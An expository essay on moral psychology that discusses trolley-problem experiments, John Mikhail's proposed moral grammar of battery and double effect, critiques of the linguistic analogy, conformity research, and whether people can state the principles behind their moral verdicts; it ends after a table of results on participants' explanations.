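# Unconscious Rules and Social Conformity in Moral Judgment

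## Moral verdicts, hidden rules and the pull of the group

Psychologists use the term "moral judgment" to mean a verdict that an act is permissible, forbidden or obligatory. This verdict is distinct from what the person judging would do in the same position and from the reasons they give afterwards. People often reach such verdicts in seconds. One explanation is that the mind unconsciously applies rules to features of the act, such as who caused the harm and whether that person meant to cause it. Experimenters have found that people also shift their verdicts towards those of a group. It is not obvious how the two ideas fit together, because a verdict settled by a rule in the person's own mind should not depend on what other people think.

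### Two runaway trains

Much of the evidence comes from website visitors' responses to two short stories in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007).

In the switch case, Denise is a passenger on a train. The driver shouts that the brakes have failed and then faints from the shock. Five people are on the track ahead, and the banks are so steep that they cannot get off in time. A side track leads off to the right, and one person is on it. Denise can turn the train onto the side track, killing the one, or refrain, letting the five die. Is it morally permissible for her to turn the train?

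In the footbridge case, Frank is standing on a bridge over train tracks. He knows trains and can see that the one approaching is out of control. Five people are on the track below, between steep banks. The only thing heavy enough to stop the train is a large man with a backpack, who is also on the bridge. Frank can shove the man onto the track, killing him, or refrain, letting the five die. Is it morally permissible for him to shove the man?

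Philosophers devised these cases long before psychologists used them. In 1967, the British philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram. She argued that he may steer towards one person rather than five because he kills somebody whatever he does, and killing five is worse than killing one. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replied with a bystander at a switch. The bystander kills nobody by standing still, so Foot's explanation does not cover her, but Thomson thought she may still throw the switch. Denise, as a passenger, is in much the same position. The footbridge case comes from an earlier Thomson paper, published in 1976, which also gave the trolley problem its name, according to Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020).

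Of the people who saw Denise's case first, 89% judged her act permissible, while 11% of those who saw Frank's case first judged his act permissible. Hauser and colleagues compared only first answers so that neither case could influence answers to the other. If the two groups were alike, at least 78% of people (89% minus 11%) would permit what Denise does and forbid what Frank does.

In both stories one person dies and five are saved, so anyone who judges them differently must be responding to something else. Frank uses the man's death to save the five, while Denise merely foresees a death. Frank exposes someone to a new threat, while Denise redirects an existing one. Frank also physically touches his victim. Any of these differences, or some mixture of them, would produce the split. Most people could not say which had influenced them. Among those who judged the two cases differently and gave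 an explanation that the researchers could use, only 30% named a factual difference between the stories, even though the researchers accepted any factual difference.

For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 people and found more support for the sacrifice in the switch case than in the footbridge case in every country. On average across countries, 81% endorsed throwing the switch and 51% endorsed the push, far above the 11% reported earlier. The wording of the question may partly explain the higher figure, since they asked what the man should do, not what he may do. Their volunteers were also unusual. Among those who filled in an optional survey, three quarters were men and three quarters were under 32. The evidence for a gap between the two cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that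 most people forbid the push.

Researchers call a refusal to harm one person to save more a deontological response, after moral theories on which duties and rights limit what one may do for the sake of good results. They call accepting the harm a consequentialist or utilitarian response, after theories that judge acts by their outcomes. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), who ran such dilemmas in 45 countries, warn in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* that these names label responses, and that a person can give an answer consistent with a theory without holding that theory. Some deontological rules would even allow a person to pull the lever. Someone who says yes to Denise and no to Frank has given one response of each kind and probably holds neither kind of theory.

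### What it means to compute a verdict

A mind computes a verdict when it takes an input, builds a representation of it, performs some operation on that representation and delivers an output. In Frank's case, the input is the story as the reader hears it. The representation leaves out much of the story, such as Frank's name, and keeps who does what to whom, in what order and to what end. The operation could be to check, using a test that Thomson considered, whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. If not, the agent is using the victim, and the output is "forbidden". Denise could still save the five, since an empty side track would serve her just as well, but Frank could not.

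Thomson thought this test too simple as it stands, and here it only shows how the four parts work. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) proposes a much fuller model, with rules taken from law.

Mikhail also relies on the vision neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 distinction between three levels at which one can understand any system that processes information.

- The computational level concerns what the system works out, and why. A supermarket till works out the sum of the prices, because the shop wants to charge once for each item.
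- At the algorithmic level one asks about the steps and the notation. Two diners check the same restaurant bill. One adds column by column and carries; the other rounds every price up and takes off the excess at the end. They reach the same total by different routes.
- The implementational level is about the physical stuff. An old mechanical till adds with gears and a pocket calculator with a chip, though both may carry digits in the same way.

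Answering a question at one level leaves the questions at the other levels largely open. Mikhail focuses mostly on the computational level, where verdicts on trolley cases are also most informative. The figures of 89% and 11% relate inputs to outputs. They constrain any account of the steps in between, but many different sequences of steps would fit them, as would more than one explanation of what happens in the brain.

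Work in this literature often combines the claims that moral judgment is computed, that the computation follows rules, and that it is unconscious. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next.

Of these claims, the claim that moral judgment is computed assumes the least. Even a theorist who thinks we condemn Frank because we feel a flash of alarm has to explain why we feel it about Frank and not about Denise. Hauser, Young and Cushman argue in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* that, whatever part emotion plays, the mind must first work out who did what, with what intention and with what result.

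The claim that moral judgment uses rules is a further commitment. A rule in this sense is a general condition with placeholders for, say, an agent, an intention and a harm, and it applies to any act that fills them. A mind without rules could compare each new case with remembered ones and judge by resemblance, or add up many small considerations, none of them decisive. Its verdicts could match those of a rule-follower over a long run of cases. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) call a factor a "principle" if changing it alone consistently changes people's verdicts, and they expressly assume nothing about the psychological mechanism behind it. An operative principle is likewise one that accounts for a person's pattern of verdicts, so finding one does not establish that the mind stores a rule.

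Whether the process is conscious is another separate question. The diner who adds column by column follows rules and can recite them, but a baseball player who runs to where a fly ball will land solves a problem about trajectories without being able to write down how.

A hidden moral rule could still be learned rather than innate, and it could be wrong. Most adults keep a fairly regular distance from a stranger in conversation, though few could state it. That distance varies between countries, so they presumably learned it. A recruiter may consistently mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names without realizing it, and be horrified to find out.

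### The comparison with grammar

The idea that people judge by principles they cannot state took its modern form from a comparison with language. The political philosopher John Rawls made the comparison in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in a passage that Hauser, Young and Cushman take as their starting point. Native speakers can tell a well-formed sentence from a malformed one. Linguists try to formulate principles that would sort sentences in the same way, and this has required theory that goes far beyond the grammar people learn at school. Rawls thought the sense of justice was "presumably" similar, and he saw no reason to expect familiar moral precepts to describe it adequately. The passage proposes a way of doing moral theory and is not based on experiments.

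The linguistics came from Noam Chomsky. Any speaker of English accepts "Romeo loves Juliet" and rejects "Him loves her", but few can explain why. Chomsky treated such knowledge as tacit and distinguished competence, the knowledge a person has, from performance, how the person uses it when tired, hurried, arguing or facing a large audience. A speaker can therefore mangle a sentence in front of a crowd and still know English grammar.

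Applying the same idea to morals leads to the hypothesis of a moral grammar, an unconscious system of rules that assigns a moral status to acts much as a grammar assigns structure to sentences. The analogy is also a reason for researchers to be careful with people's explanations, because the principles people cite to justify a verdict (their expressed principles) may differ from the ones they used to reach it (their operative principles). The comparison is not perfect. Hauser, Young and Cushman concede that people who learn which moral principles are at work may start to apply them deliberately, whereas linguists who know the rules of contraction talk like everybody else.

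Lawrence Kohlberg, who led moral psychology for much of the later twentieth century, told people a story, such as that of a man who steals a drug he cannot afford to save his dying wife, and asked what the man should do and why. He scored only their reasons. Two children who gave opposite verdicts could be placed at the same one of his six stages if they reasoned alike, and the highest stage was for people who could justify their decisions by a principle such as Kant's, that one must never treat a person merely as a means. His method took for granted that reasoning comes first and produces the verdict. Hauser, Young and Cushman compare this to asking small children why nobody says "Where Frank's?", on the assumption that they can state the rule their speech follows. The criticism is fair as far as it goes, but the same critics call the evidence on Kohlberg's stages rich and reliable. It remains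 good evidence about how people learn to argue, though not about whether their arguments produce their verdicts.

### The pull of the group

At the third of Kohlberg's stages of moral development, people judge what is right by what will win the approval of the people around them. At later stages, they no longer reason this way. Yet adults yield to a group even on questions far simpler than Kohlberg's moral dilemmas.

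The best-known demonstration is a series of experiments that the social psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the early 1950s. He seated a student in a group of seven to nine and showed them a line beside three others. Each person in turn said aloud which of the three had the same length as the first. People judging alone almost never got it wrong. But everyone in the group except the student was working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The student sat at or near the end of the row and so heard most or all of their answers before speaking.

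On those rounds the students went along with the group about a third of the time. About a quarter of them never did, and a few did nearly every time. The majority's power depended heavily on unanimity. When Asch gave the student a single ally who answered correctly, conformity dropped to a fraction of its former level. In interviews afterwards, some who had yielded told Asch they had come to think the group must be right. Others had known it was wrong but had not wanted to stand out.

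In 1955 the social psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard gave the two motives for conforming the names that researchers still use. Informational influence is following others because one takes their view as evidence, and normative influence is following them to gain approval or avoid disapproval. Researchers also distinguish compliance, a change only in what a person says, from acceptance, a change in what the person believes. Informational influence often leads to acceptance and normative influence to compliance, but a person who repeats an opinion to keep the peace may come to believe it. Letting people answer anonymously is a partial test of whether they are only complying. When Deutsch and Gerard did this, conformity fell but did not disappear, so the wish to be seen agreeing did not explain all of it.

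Asch could check with a ruler which line was longer, so every student who went along with the group was plainly mistaken. Later experimenters have used moral dilemmas instead of lines, and they have no comparable way to check whether Frank may push. Grammar can at least be checked against how people speak: if all English speakers came to say "Him loves her", it would be good English. Few people think that universal approval would make the push all right in the same way.

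Moral conformity is a change in a stated judgment towards the judgment of others, caused by learning what they judge. Since there is no agreed answer to check against, an experimenter cannot count errors and has to compare people who have learned what others judge with people who have not. Agreement alone does not show conformity, since the 89% who permitted Denise's act agreed with one another without the test having shown them anyone else's answer. It is also unclear how far someone who conforms has made a mistake. Seven people's reports are good evidence about the length of a line, but thoughtful people disagree about whether seven opinions are good evidence about the morality of a killing.

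Social pressure may also affect people's answers long before they enter a laboratory. Awad and colleagues found less support for sacrifice in countries where people have few chances to replace their friends and partners. The correlation between the ease of forming new relationships and support for sacrifice was 0.67 in the switch case and 0.64 in the footbridge case. Other research, most of it Western, shows that people who endorse such sacrifices strike others as less trustworthy, and Awad and colleagues suggest that this reputation does more harm where relationships are hard to replace. The pressure might keep people from voicing the view, or it might change their attitudes until the sacrifice becomes "unthinkable". A correlation between countries cannot show which of these happens. The difference matters because pressure that only silences people affects their performance and leaves their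 competence unchanged, whereas pressure that changes what they can seriously consider has helped shape the rules themselves.

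## How a moral grammar would compute a verdict

John Mikhail, a law professor at Georgetown University, has worked out the most detailed proposal about what the hidden rules might be. He points out that lawyers classify what Denise and Frank do as cases of necessity, in which somebody commits what would ordinarily be a wrong to prevent a greater harm. In *Universal moral grammar* he suggests that ordinary people handle such cases as intuitive lawyers, and that two rules from the law, the prohibition of intentional battery and the principle of double effect, account for their verdicts on an indefinitely large number of them.

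Neither rule refers to trains, switches or bridges, so people have to see a passenger turning a train as an act with a purpose, a victim and some unwanted results before they can apply either rule. Most of the model describes how a reader turns a few sentences of story into a structural description, a mental representation of the act that orders its parts by time, cause and intention. The reader applies the deontic rules, which specify what is forbidden, permitted or required, only at the end.

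### From the story to the act

Mikhail breaks the conversion into stages. Applied to Denise, they run roughly like this.

1. The reader picks out descriptions of what happens. Denise throws a switch, the train turns, the train hits a man, the man dies and five people live.
2. The reader puts these events in order of time. Mikhail dates everything from the agent's own movement, which he places at t(0). The train turns a little later, at t(+n), and reaches the man later still.
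3. The reader works out what causes what. Some verbs help, since to kill someone is to cause that person's death.
4. The reader marks the effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing a death is good.
5. The reader works out what Denise is trying to do. With no evidence about her motives, the reader assumes that she wants the good effect. Saving the five becomes her end, the events that lead from her movement to that end become her means, and anything else she causes becomes a side effect.
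6. The reader recognises some of these events as familiar wrongs, such as battery or homicide, and marks them in the description.

Mikhail draws the finished description as an "act tree", with the agent's movement at the bottom, the means above it, the goal at the top, and the side effects on a branch.

The assumption about Denise's motives is easy to miss because it comes so naturally. Every act has many effects, and an observer has to decide which of them the person intended. *Presumed Innocent* (Levine, Mikhail and Leslie, 2018) gives the example of a student who raises her hand in class. She also catches the eye of the student behind her, makes a small breeze and adds one to the number of raised hands, yet nobody thinks she raised her hand to make a breeze. The paper argues that earlier psychological theories of how people infer goals have trouble with an unfamiliar act that has two conspicuous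 effects. One theory holds that observers pick the goal the act achieves most efficiently, but Denise's act is an efficient way both to save five people and to kill one.

Their solution is a presumption of innocence. If an act has a good and a bad effect, observers presume that the agent intends only the good one, unless they learn otherwise. The researchers report experiments with adults and preschool children that support this. They leave open whether people learn the presumption from experience or have it from the start.

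Demont (2013), in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, considers this presumption highly problematic. He argues that if people pursue good and avoid evil by instinct, then someone who sets out to do evil has a defective instinct, and we should treat wrongdoers instead of punishing them. But this objection confuses the person who acts with the person who judges. The presumption concerns how observers read other people when they have no other information. It does not imply that people usually mean well, and an observer who learns that Denise hated the man on the side track can drop it.

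### What counts as battery

The legal concept of battery is wider than a beating, and can cover cases like Denise's, in which she never goes near her victim. Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, takes his definition from the Restatements of Torts, which summarise American law on private wrongs. Harmful battery has three elements: an act, an intention to bring about a harmful or offensive contact, and a resulting harmful contact.

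An act in this sense is only a voluntary movement of the body. If someone fires a pistol at a neighbour, the act is the movement of the hand, and the bullet's arrival is a consequence. Failing to move is not an act, so Denise would commit no battery against the five by standing still. The model therefore does not have to weigh five batteries against one.

Contact covers much more than touching. Someone who kicks a horse makes contact with its rider. So does a child who pulls a chair away as an elderly woman sits down, even though the ground hurts her. Steering a train into a man is also contact, so both Denise and Frank commit battery. Mikhail concludes that battery cannot be what distinguishes the two cases.

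Frank's and Denise's cases differ in the kind of intention involved. American law uses "intent" both for wanting a result and for being practically certain that it will follow. Oddly, this means that a golfer who tries his hardest to clear a pond, though sure he cannot, legally intends to lose his ball in the water. Mikhail therefore divides battery into two kinds. In purposeful battery, such as Frank's, the harmful contact is part of what the agent aims at. In knowing battery, such as Denise's, the agent foresees the contact without aiming at it.

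An act can have all three elements of battery and still be permissible if there is a defence. The most familiar defence is consent, which allows boxers to hit each other and surgeons to cut people open. Consent may be express, implied by the situation, or hypothetical, as when a doctor treats an unconscious patient who would surely have agreed. Privilege covers other recognised justifications, such as self-defence. The first Restatement, from the 1930s, included the absence of consent and privilege in the definition of battery. The 1965 version dealt with them separately, which Mikhail prefers because it separates a simple wrong from the complicated reasoning that may justify it. *Any Animal Whatever* (2014), the version published in *Ethics*, argues that the elements of the simple wrong may be building blocks of moral cognition in other animals as well as in humans, while at least some of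 the rules behind the justifications seem to be uniquely human.

Demont asks how an ordinary person acquires a concept that lawyers needed so many words to define. He says it is hard to imagine what would verify that a child tacitly grasps battery as touching somebody without express, implied or hypothetical consent. Whether any of this is innate is a separate debate, but the division between wrong and defence somewhat weakens the objection, because a child who can recognise a movement, an aim and an injury has most of what the basic concept requires and can learn about consent later.

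### The two trees and the two verdicts

*Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017), a set of lecture slides, has both act trees with every part labelled and dated.

In Denise's tree, she throws the switch at t(0) and the train turns at t(+n). The five are safe at that moment, so the trunk ends there. The train hits the man afterward, at t(+n+o), which is a battery, and he dies later, which is a homicide. Both events are on the side branch.

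Frank takes hold of the man shortly before t(0), throws him at t(0) and so causes the train to hit him at t(+n). The five are safe only after the collision, at t(+n+o). The grabbing, the throwing and the collision are all batteries, and they are on the trunk, between Frank's first movement and his goal. The man's death is on the side branch.

| | Switch (Denise) | Footbridge (Frank) |
|---|---|---|
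| End | Keeping the train from killing the five | Keeping the train from killing the five |
| Means | Throwing the switch, turning the train | Grabbing the man, throwing him, causing the train to hit him |
| Side effects | The train hits the man; he dies | The man dies |
| Place of the battery | Side effect | Means |
| Place of the homicide | Side effect | Side effect |

The prohibition of battery forbids purposely or knowingly causing harmful contact with another person without consent. The prohibition of homicide likewise forbids causing death. Both hold unless there is a justification, such as the one supplied by the principle of double effect. In Mikhail's version of that principle, an otherwise forbidden act is permissible if the agent does not aim at the prohibited wrong, either as an end or as a means; the agent aims at the good effect; the good effect outweighs the bad; and no morally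 better alternative is available. Mikhail's formal model, presented in the book chapter *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence* (2011), also includes a principle of natural liberty, which permits anything that is not forbidden.

Denise knowingly causes a harmful contact and a death, without the man's consent, so both prohibitions apply to her. But she also meets all the conditions of double effect. The battery and the homicide are side effects off the trunk of the act tree, she is trying to save the five, five lives outweigh one, and she has no better option. Her act is therefore permissible despite the prohibitions.

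Frank also breaks both prohibitions. Five lives still outweigh one, and he too has no better option. But the battery is his means of stopping the train, which violates the requirement that the wrong must not be a means, so his act remains forbidden.

The model treats the death of Frank's victim as a side effect. Frank could say in his defence that he only needed something heavy in front of the train, and would have been glad if the man had survived. Philosophers have long worried that this kind of excuse makes double effect useless, since almost any killer can say that the plan didn't require the death itself. Mikhail answers by basing the verdict on battery instead, because Frank cannot deny that he needed the train to hit the man.

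This answer creates a problem when the harm is small. Suppose that the only way to reach the emergency brake is to shove a bystander aside, and that he breaks a finger. If the plan includes moving his body without his consent, a harmful contact is on the trunk here as well, and the principle of double effect as stated does not permit the shove. Most people would surely allow it. The model can add a further privilege for small harms, and the law has many it could borrow, but the two rules alone do not produce the right verdict.

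Mikhail tested the pair of train cases in 1998, in work with Cristina Sorrentino and the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* gives the result for 40 people. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far the answers depart from what one would expect if the case made no difference, was 29.0. A value that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. If the 40 people were in two equal groups, it fits a split such as 19 out of 20 permitting the switch and 2 out of 20 permitting the push. Mikhail built his model to explain this large gap, but the other differences between the two stories could explain it equally well. Later and much larger experiments vary the means/side-effect distinction on its own.

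### The argument for moral grammar

Besides the example of the two trains, Mikhail gives the following general argument that the mind must contain something like a grammar.

1. People can judge indefinitely many acts that they have never come across before.
2. Their verdicts are systematic, in that they change in regular ways with certain features of the act.
3. The words of a story, or the sight of an act, do not contain those features.
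4. So the mind must supply the features itself, and it does so by rule.

Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, describes this as an inference to the best explanation. The strength of such an argument depends on how much better its explanation is than the rival ones. Mikhail himself writes in *Universal moral grammar* that none of the evidence is conclusive.

People can clearly judge new cases. In *“Ought Implies Can” as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, Kürthy (2019) imagines a man, Roy, who is walking alone in a forest, miles from the nearest village, when he sees a small girl he has never met drowning in a pond. Readers know at once that Roy must help her, without needing to recall a similar case. Nobody can store a separate verdict for every possible act, so the mind must have some way of extending what it knows to new ones.

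People's ability to judge new moral cases does not show that the mind judges them by rule. People can tell whether they like a smell they have never smelled before, and nobody concludes from this that they have a grammar of smells. Kürthy, who sides with Mikhail, agrees that the argument needs amending but thinks an amended version still shows that moral psychology needs principles.

Demont argues against Mikhail that a rational person knows more about her moral intuitions than a computational theory can capture. She can tell whether she will be able to reach a verdict, Demont says, while computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can tell in advance, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish. This is not convincing, because the proof concerns all possible programs, and it is easy to show that many particular ones finish, including one that goes through a short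 story once, draws a small tree and checks a handful of rules.

A more serious question is whether the verdicts are systematic. Martin collects evidence of patterns that the two rules do not predict. Sizeable minorities disagree with the usual verdict on some trolley cases. Men's and women's verdicts differ somewhat. People also favour the young, their relatives and members of their own group, though neither the prohibition of battery nor the principle of double effect refers to age or kinship. Martin concludes that either Mikhail has the wrong rules or a moral grammar is the wrong kind of model.

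A defender can answer by adding rules, such as special duties to one's own children, which the law already recognises. A defender can also attribute some of the deviations to performance. Both answers are reasonable, but both can be abused. If theorists add a rule for every awkward result, the rules merely restate the results. The appeal to performance is worse if the only evidence that someone judged badly is that they disagreed with the theory. Demont raises a version of this worry. Following Rawls, Mikhail wants to explain only "considered judgments", the ones that reflect people's underlying competence. But the researchers who construct the theory also decide which judgments qualify, and if the theory guides their choice, its predictions come out true trivially. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the criteria beforehand. For instance, they could discard answers from people who misremember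 the story, whatever those people said about Frank, but they could not discard the answers of the 11% who permitted the push just because they permitted it.

The most interesting of the three premises is that the story lacks the features that matter. Nothing in either story is labelled a means, a side effect or battery, so a reader who is sensitive to these must have supplied them. Readers must also supply the intention, since they are never told what Denise wants. But experimenters give readers more help than the premise suggests. Hauser and his colleagues described Denise's options as killing the one and letting the five die, which gives the reader part of the causal analysis. They also described the man on the bridge as the only thing heavy enough to stop the train, which comes close to telling the reader that Frank would use him to stop it. The premise is more plausible outside the laboratory,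 where people often judge what they see for themselves.

### Fitting a rule and following one

Even if all three premises hold and Mikhail's rules predict every verdict, that would not show that people have the rules in their minds. Kepler's laws predict how planets move, although planets contain no representation of those laws.

A judge could permit Denise's act and forbid Frank's without having anything that deserves to be called a grammar. One imaginary judge has never formed a rule and instead compares each act with similar cases she remembers. Frank's act reminds her of people who push others in front of trains, which everyone she knows condemns. Denise's act reminds her of a driver who swerves away from a crowd and hits one person, which she has heard people forgive. A second judge adds up points against each act, with a set number for each death, extra points for laying hands on the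 victim, and further points for making use of him. With suitable point values, the second judge reaches the same verdicts as the first.

Their verdicts can differ from Mikhail's in new cases. If Frank opens a trapdoor under the man instead of pushing him, the battery is still a means and Mikhail's rules still forbid the act. The judge who goes by resemblance may waver, because a trapdoor looks rather like a switch. The judge who adds up points removes those for touching the victim, and the total may drop low enough to change her verdict. Experiments can therefore favour one account over another, provided they change one feature at a time and use cases unlike those people have met before. Even then, a resemblance theory is hard to refute if it allows people to remember acts by their structure as well as their appearance, because someone who classifies past cases as "harm used as a means" is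 close to having the rule.

Language provides some evidence for the act tree that does not depend on moral verdicts. As Mikhail notes in the 2013 draft of *Any Animal Whatever*, most people would balk at the statement that the man turned the train in order to kill the person on the side track, but would accept that he turned it in order to save the five. Their reactions to "in order to" show what they take to be the end and the means, without anyone asking them whether the act was wrong. In *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018) propose act trees as a tool for studying how people represent what others do. Across several studies, they use the trees to generate new experiments, extend the method to a less familiar case and argue that it captures people's representations better than an alternative approach.

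Such evidence bears on the description of the act but leaves open how that description leads to a verdict. A person who judges by adding up points could take those points from the same tree.

The tree may not be specifically moral either. Research that Levine, Mikhail and Leslie review in *Presumed Innocent* suggests that infants see actions as directed at goals by six months, and that by twelve months they can treat an unfamiliar step as a means to a familiar goal. In one experiment, infants watched someone pull a cloth with a toy resting on it. Twelve-month-olds took the toy to be the goal. Ten-month-olds found the action ambiguous, but they too could identify the toy as the goal if they had first seen the same person reach for it. Pulling a cloth affects nobody's rights, so if infants can distinguish means from ends here, a general understanding of action could account for much of Mikhail's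 structural description. Only the labels "good" and "bad", the presumption of innocence and the deontic rules would then be specifically moral. Levine and colleagues allow that even the presumption might extend to anything people evaluate, including matters of taste or usefulness.

### Dupoux and Jacob's critique

The psychologist Emmanuel Dupoux and the philosopher Pierre Jacob raised this kind of objection in 2007, a few months after Mikhail's article appeared in the same journal. They asked whether moral competence is a self-contained module of the mind, whether it has the layered structure of a grammar, and whether moral differences between cultures resemble differences between languages. They concluded that formal concepts from grammar are of limited value for understanding moral judgment.

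Their doubt about structure matters most here. A listener hears a sentence as a string of sounds, and only the listener's grammar divides it into phrases. The layers of an act tree are different if people already need them to understand any action, whether or not it raises a moral question. In that case, moral judgment consists of evaluating a structure that another part of the mind has built. This is a much more modest task than generating the structure, and it gives less reason to speak of a moral *grammar*.

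Dupoux and Jacob's doubt about modularity starts from a real difference between grammatical and moral judgments. "Him loves her" sounds no better to English speakers when they are told it expresses a noble sentiment, but people may well change their minds about Denise if they learn that the man on the side track volunteered to be there. A defender can reply that the model predicts this change, because the man's consent is a new input. The model has a harder time explaining why an argument sometimes changes people's verdict when the facts of the case stay the same, which doesn't happen with "Him loves her".

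Susan Dwyer, a philosopher, and Marc Hauser defended the programme in 2008, complaining that its critics were rejecting good ideas along with bad ones. Dupoux and Jacob responded by asking whether this defence was really a retreat. The question is fair, because the linguistic analogy has a strong form, in which the mind contains a moral system built like a grammar, and a weak form, in which comparing morality with language is a good way of finding questions to investigate. The weak form is easy to accept. The philosopher Ron Mallon grants in his commentary, *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, that the analogy could be an important guide to research even if it turned out to be a poor one. Kürthy defends the stronger view that the mind has a mechanism specialised for moral judgment, and that none of the published objections is a serious obstacle to studying it on the model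 of linguistics.

Mikhail's own model contains a better reply to the objection about structure. On his account, people have to mark the five survivals as good and the death as bad before they can tell what Denise intends, and they need to know what she intends before they can sort means from side effects. If that is right, building the tree takes moral evaluation as well as the ability to understand why someone pulls a cloth.

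### When the verdict on the outcome changes the intention

In an experiment published in 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe showed that evaluation does affect how people describe acts, though not in the way one would expect from Mikhail's model. Knobe told people about a company chairman who learns from a vice-president that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he does not care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much money as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. When Knobe asked whether the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, 82% said yes. Other people got the same story, except that the programme would help the environment, and it did. Only 23% of them said that the chairman had helped the environment intentionally.

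The chairman's state of mind is the same in both versions, and only the side effect differs, being bad in one and good in the other. This difference should not affect whether people think he acted intentionally if they establish the facts about intention before making a moral evaluation. Hauser, Young and Cushman claim that the mind must first work out who did what, and with what intention. Their claim is therefore somewhat doubtful if they mean that this step involves no moral evaluation.

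Mikhail is in a better position, because his model already has people mark effects as good or bad before they settle on an intention. His difficulty is that people who presume innocence should treat a bad side effect as unintended, but Knobe's participants overwhelmingly called it intentional.

The best reply is that "intentionally" and "in order to" are different tests. Hardly anyone would say that the chairman started the programme in order to harm the environment. He did it to make money, knowing about the harm, so in Mikhail's terms he harmed the environment knowingly but not purposely. On an act tree the harm stays on the side branch, where Denise's battery is, and the verdicts on the two trains are unaffected.

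Mikhail does not make full use of this reply. In his 2013 draft, he cites the chief executive as another case in which the legal definition of intent, which counts knowledge as enough, gives a counterintuitive result. But under that definition the man harms the environment intentionally, which is what most of Knobe's participants said. At least where the outcome is bad, ordinary people's use of "intentionally" seems closer to lawyers' use than Mikhail allows.

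Other findings are harder to reconcile with the order of the stages. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, compares Knobe's result with one that Mark Alicke published in 1992. Alicke's participants read about a speeding driver who has an accident. They were more likely to blame him for causing it if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hiding an anniversary present. In Mikhail's model, people work out causes before they evaluate anything, so disapproval of the driver's motive should come too late to affect their judgment of who caused the crash. However, "blame for causing" combines causation with blame, so participants may have judged the cause the same way in both cases but felt less forgiving towards the man with the cocaine.

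Emotion may also enter the computation early. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* uses behavioural and neural evidence to argue that Knobe's result has two sources. Emotion leads people to call bad consequences intentional, while a sense of what is statistically normal leads them to deny that good consequences are intentional. Mikhail holds that emotions respond to appraisals that unconscious computation has already made. But if emotion helps decide what counts as intentional, it is also an input to some of those appraisals.

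Because Mikhail focuses on the computational level, he could fairly allow for this by saying that his stages specify what the mind has to work out, not a sequence of events in the brain. But the model then makes no predictions about timing and becomes harder to distinguish from any other theory that assigns the same verdicts. It would be more useful to repeat Knobe's experiment, varying how bad the side effect is while keeping the agent's plan the same, and ask whether the agent acted in order to bring the side effect about. If the answers stayed the same, the judge's disapproval would not be affecting the trunk and branches of the tree. If they shifted, people would be changing the tree to fit their view of the outcome, and the means/side-effect distinction could no longer explain their verdicts in the way that Mikhail proposes.

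## Can people state the rules they judge by?

According to the moral grammar hypothesis, people make moral judgments using rules they are not aware of. Psychologists have tested this by asking people to explain their judgments, and many people could not. But a rule can be "unconscious" in several senses, and a failure to explain is better evidence that it is unconscious in some of these senses than in others.

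A process can be unconscious in the sense that nobody can observe it in themselves. People cannot watch their own minds turn the flat images from their two eyes into a view with depth, however much optics they know. Much ordinary thinking is similar. Someone asked for seven times eight gets the answer without seeing where it came from. If the mind computes moral verdicts at all, some of the steps are surely unconscious in this sense, even when the person is arguing carefully.

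A stronger claim is that people cannot state the principle that accounts for their verdicts. They may lack the words or never have noticed the pattern in their verdicts. Experimenters can test this claim by comparing the principles people's verdicts follow (operative principles) with the ones people state (expressed principles).

People may also state a principle correctly without having used it. A driver who brakes when a ball rolls into the road can give a good reason afterwards, that a child might have been chasing it, even though she braked before she thought of any child. An explanation that fits people's verdicts is therefore weak evidence that they reached those verdicts by reasoning.

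### Eighteen pairs of cases

*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) tested three principles on 332 visitors to a website. Under the action principle, harm caused by acting is worse than the same harm caused by failing to act. Under the intention principle, harm used as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. Under the contact principle, harm is worse if the person causing it touches the victim.

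One set of stories shows how they separated the three. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a moving boxcar, which slows down and spares five people. The other stories each change one thing:

- Jeff does not pull a lever that would keep the man from falling. Comparing him with Evan tests the action principle.
- Frank pushes the man off by hand, which tests the contact principle.
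- Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, and the same lever happens to drop a man in front of it there. The five would be safe without him, so this tests the intention principle.

The researchers used 18 such pairs, six for each principle. Participants rated every act on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The average ratings differed significantly in the predicted direction in 17 pairs, and the remaining pair showed a difference in the same direction that was not significant. Many of the differences were small. Dennis's act scored half a point higher than Evan's, and Evan's scored about one point higher than Frank's. In four of the other five intention pairs, the difference was 0.3 points or less.

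The researchers then showed each participant up to five pairs that the participant had rated as the principle predicts, with the two texts side by side. They reminded participants which act they had rated as more permissible and asked them to explain why. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference that could account for the ratings. In 95% of the sufficient explanations, this was the difference the researchers had in mind.

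| | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest difference in ratings | 0.26 to 1.69 | 0.24 to 1.12 | 0.10 to 1.07 |
| Sufficient explanation | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Explanation that did not fit the ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Unsure how to explain | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Claimed a slip, or added facts to the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

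Some explanations fell into more than one category, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

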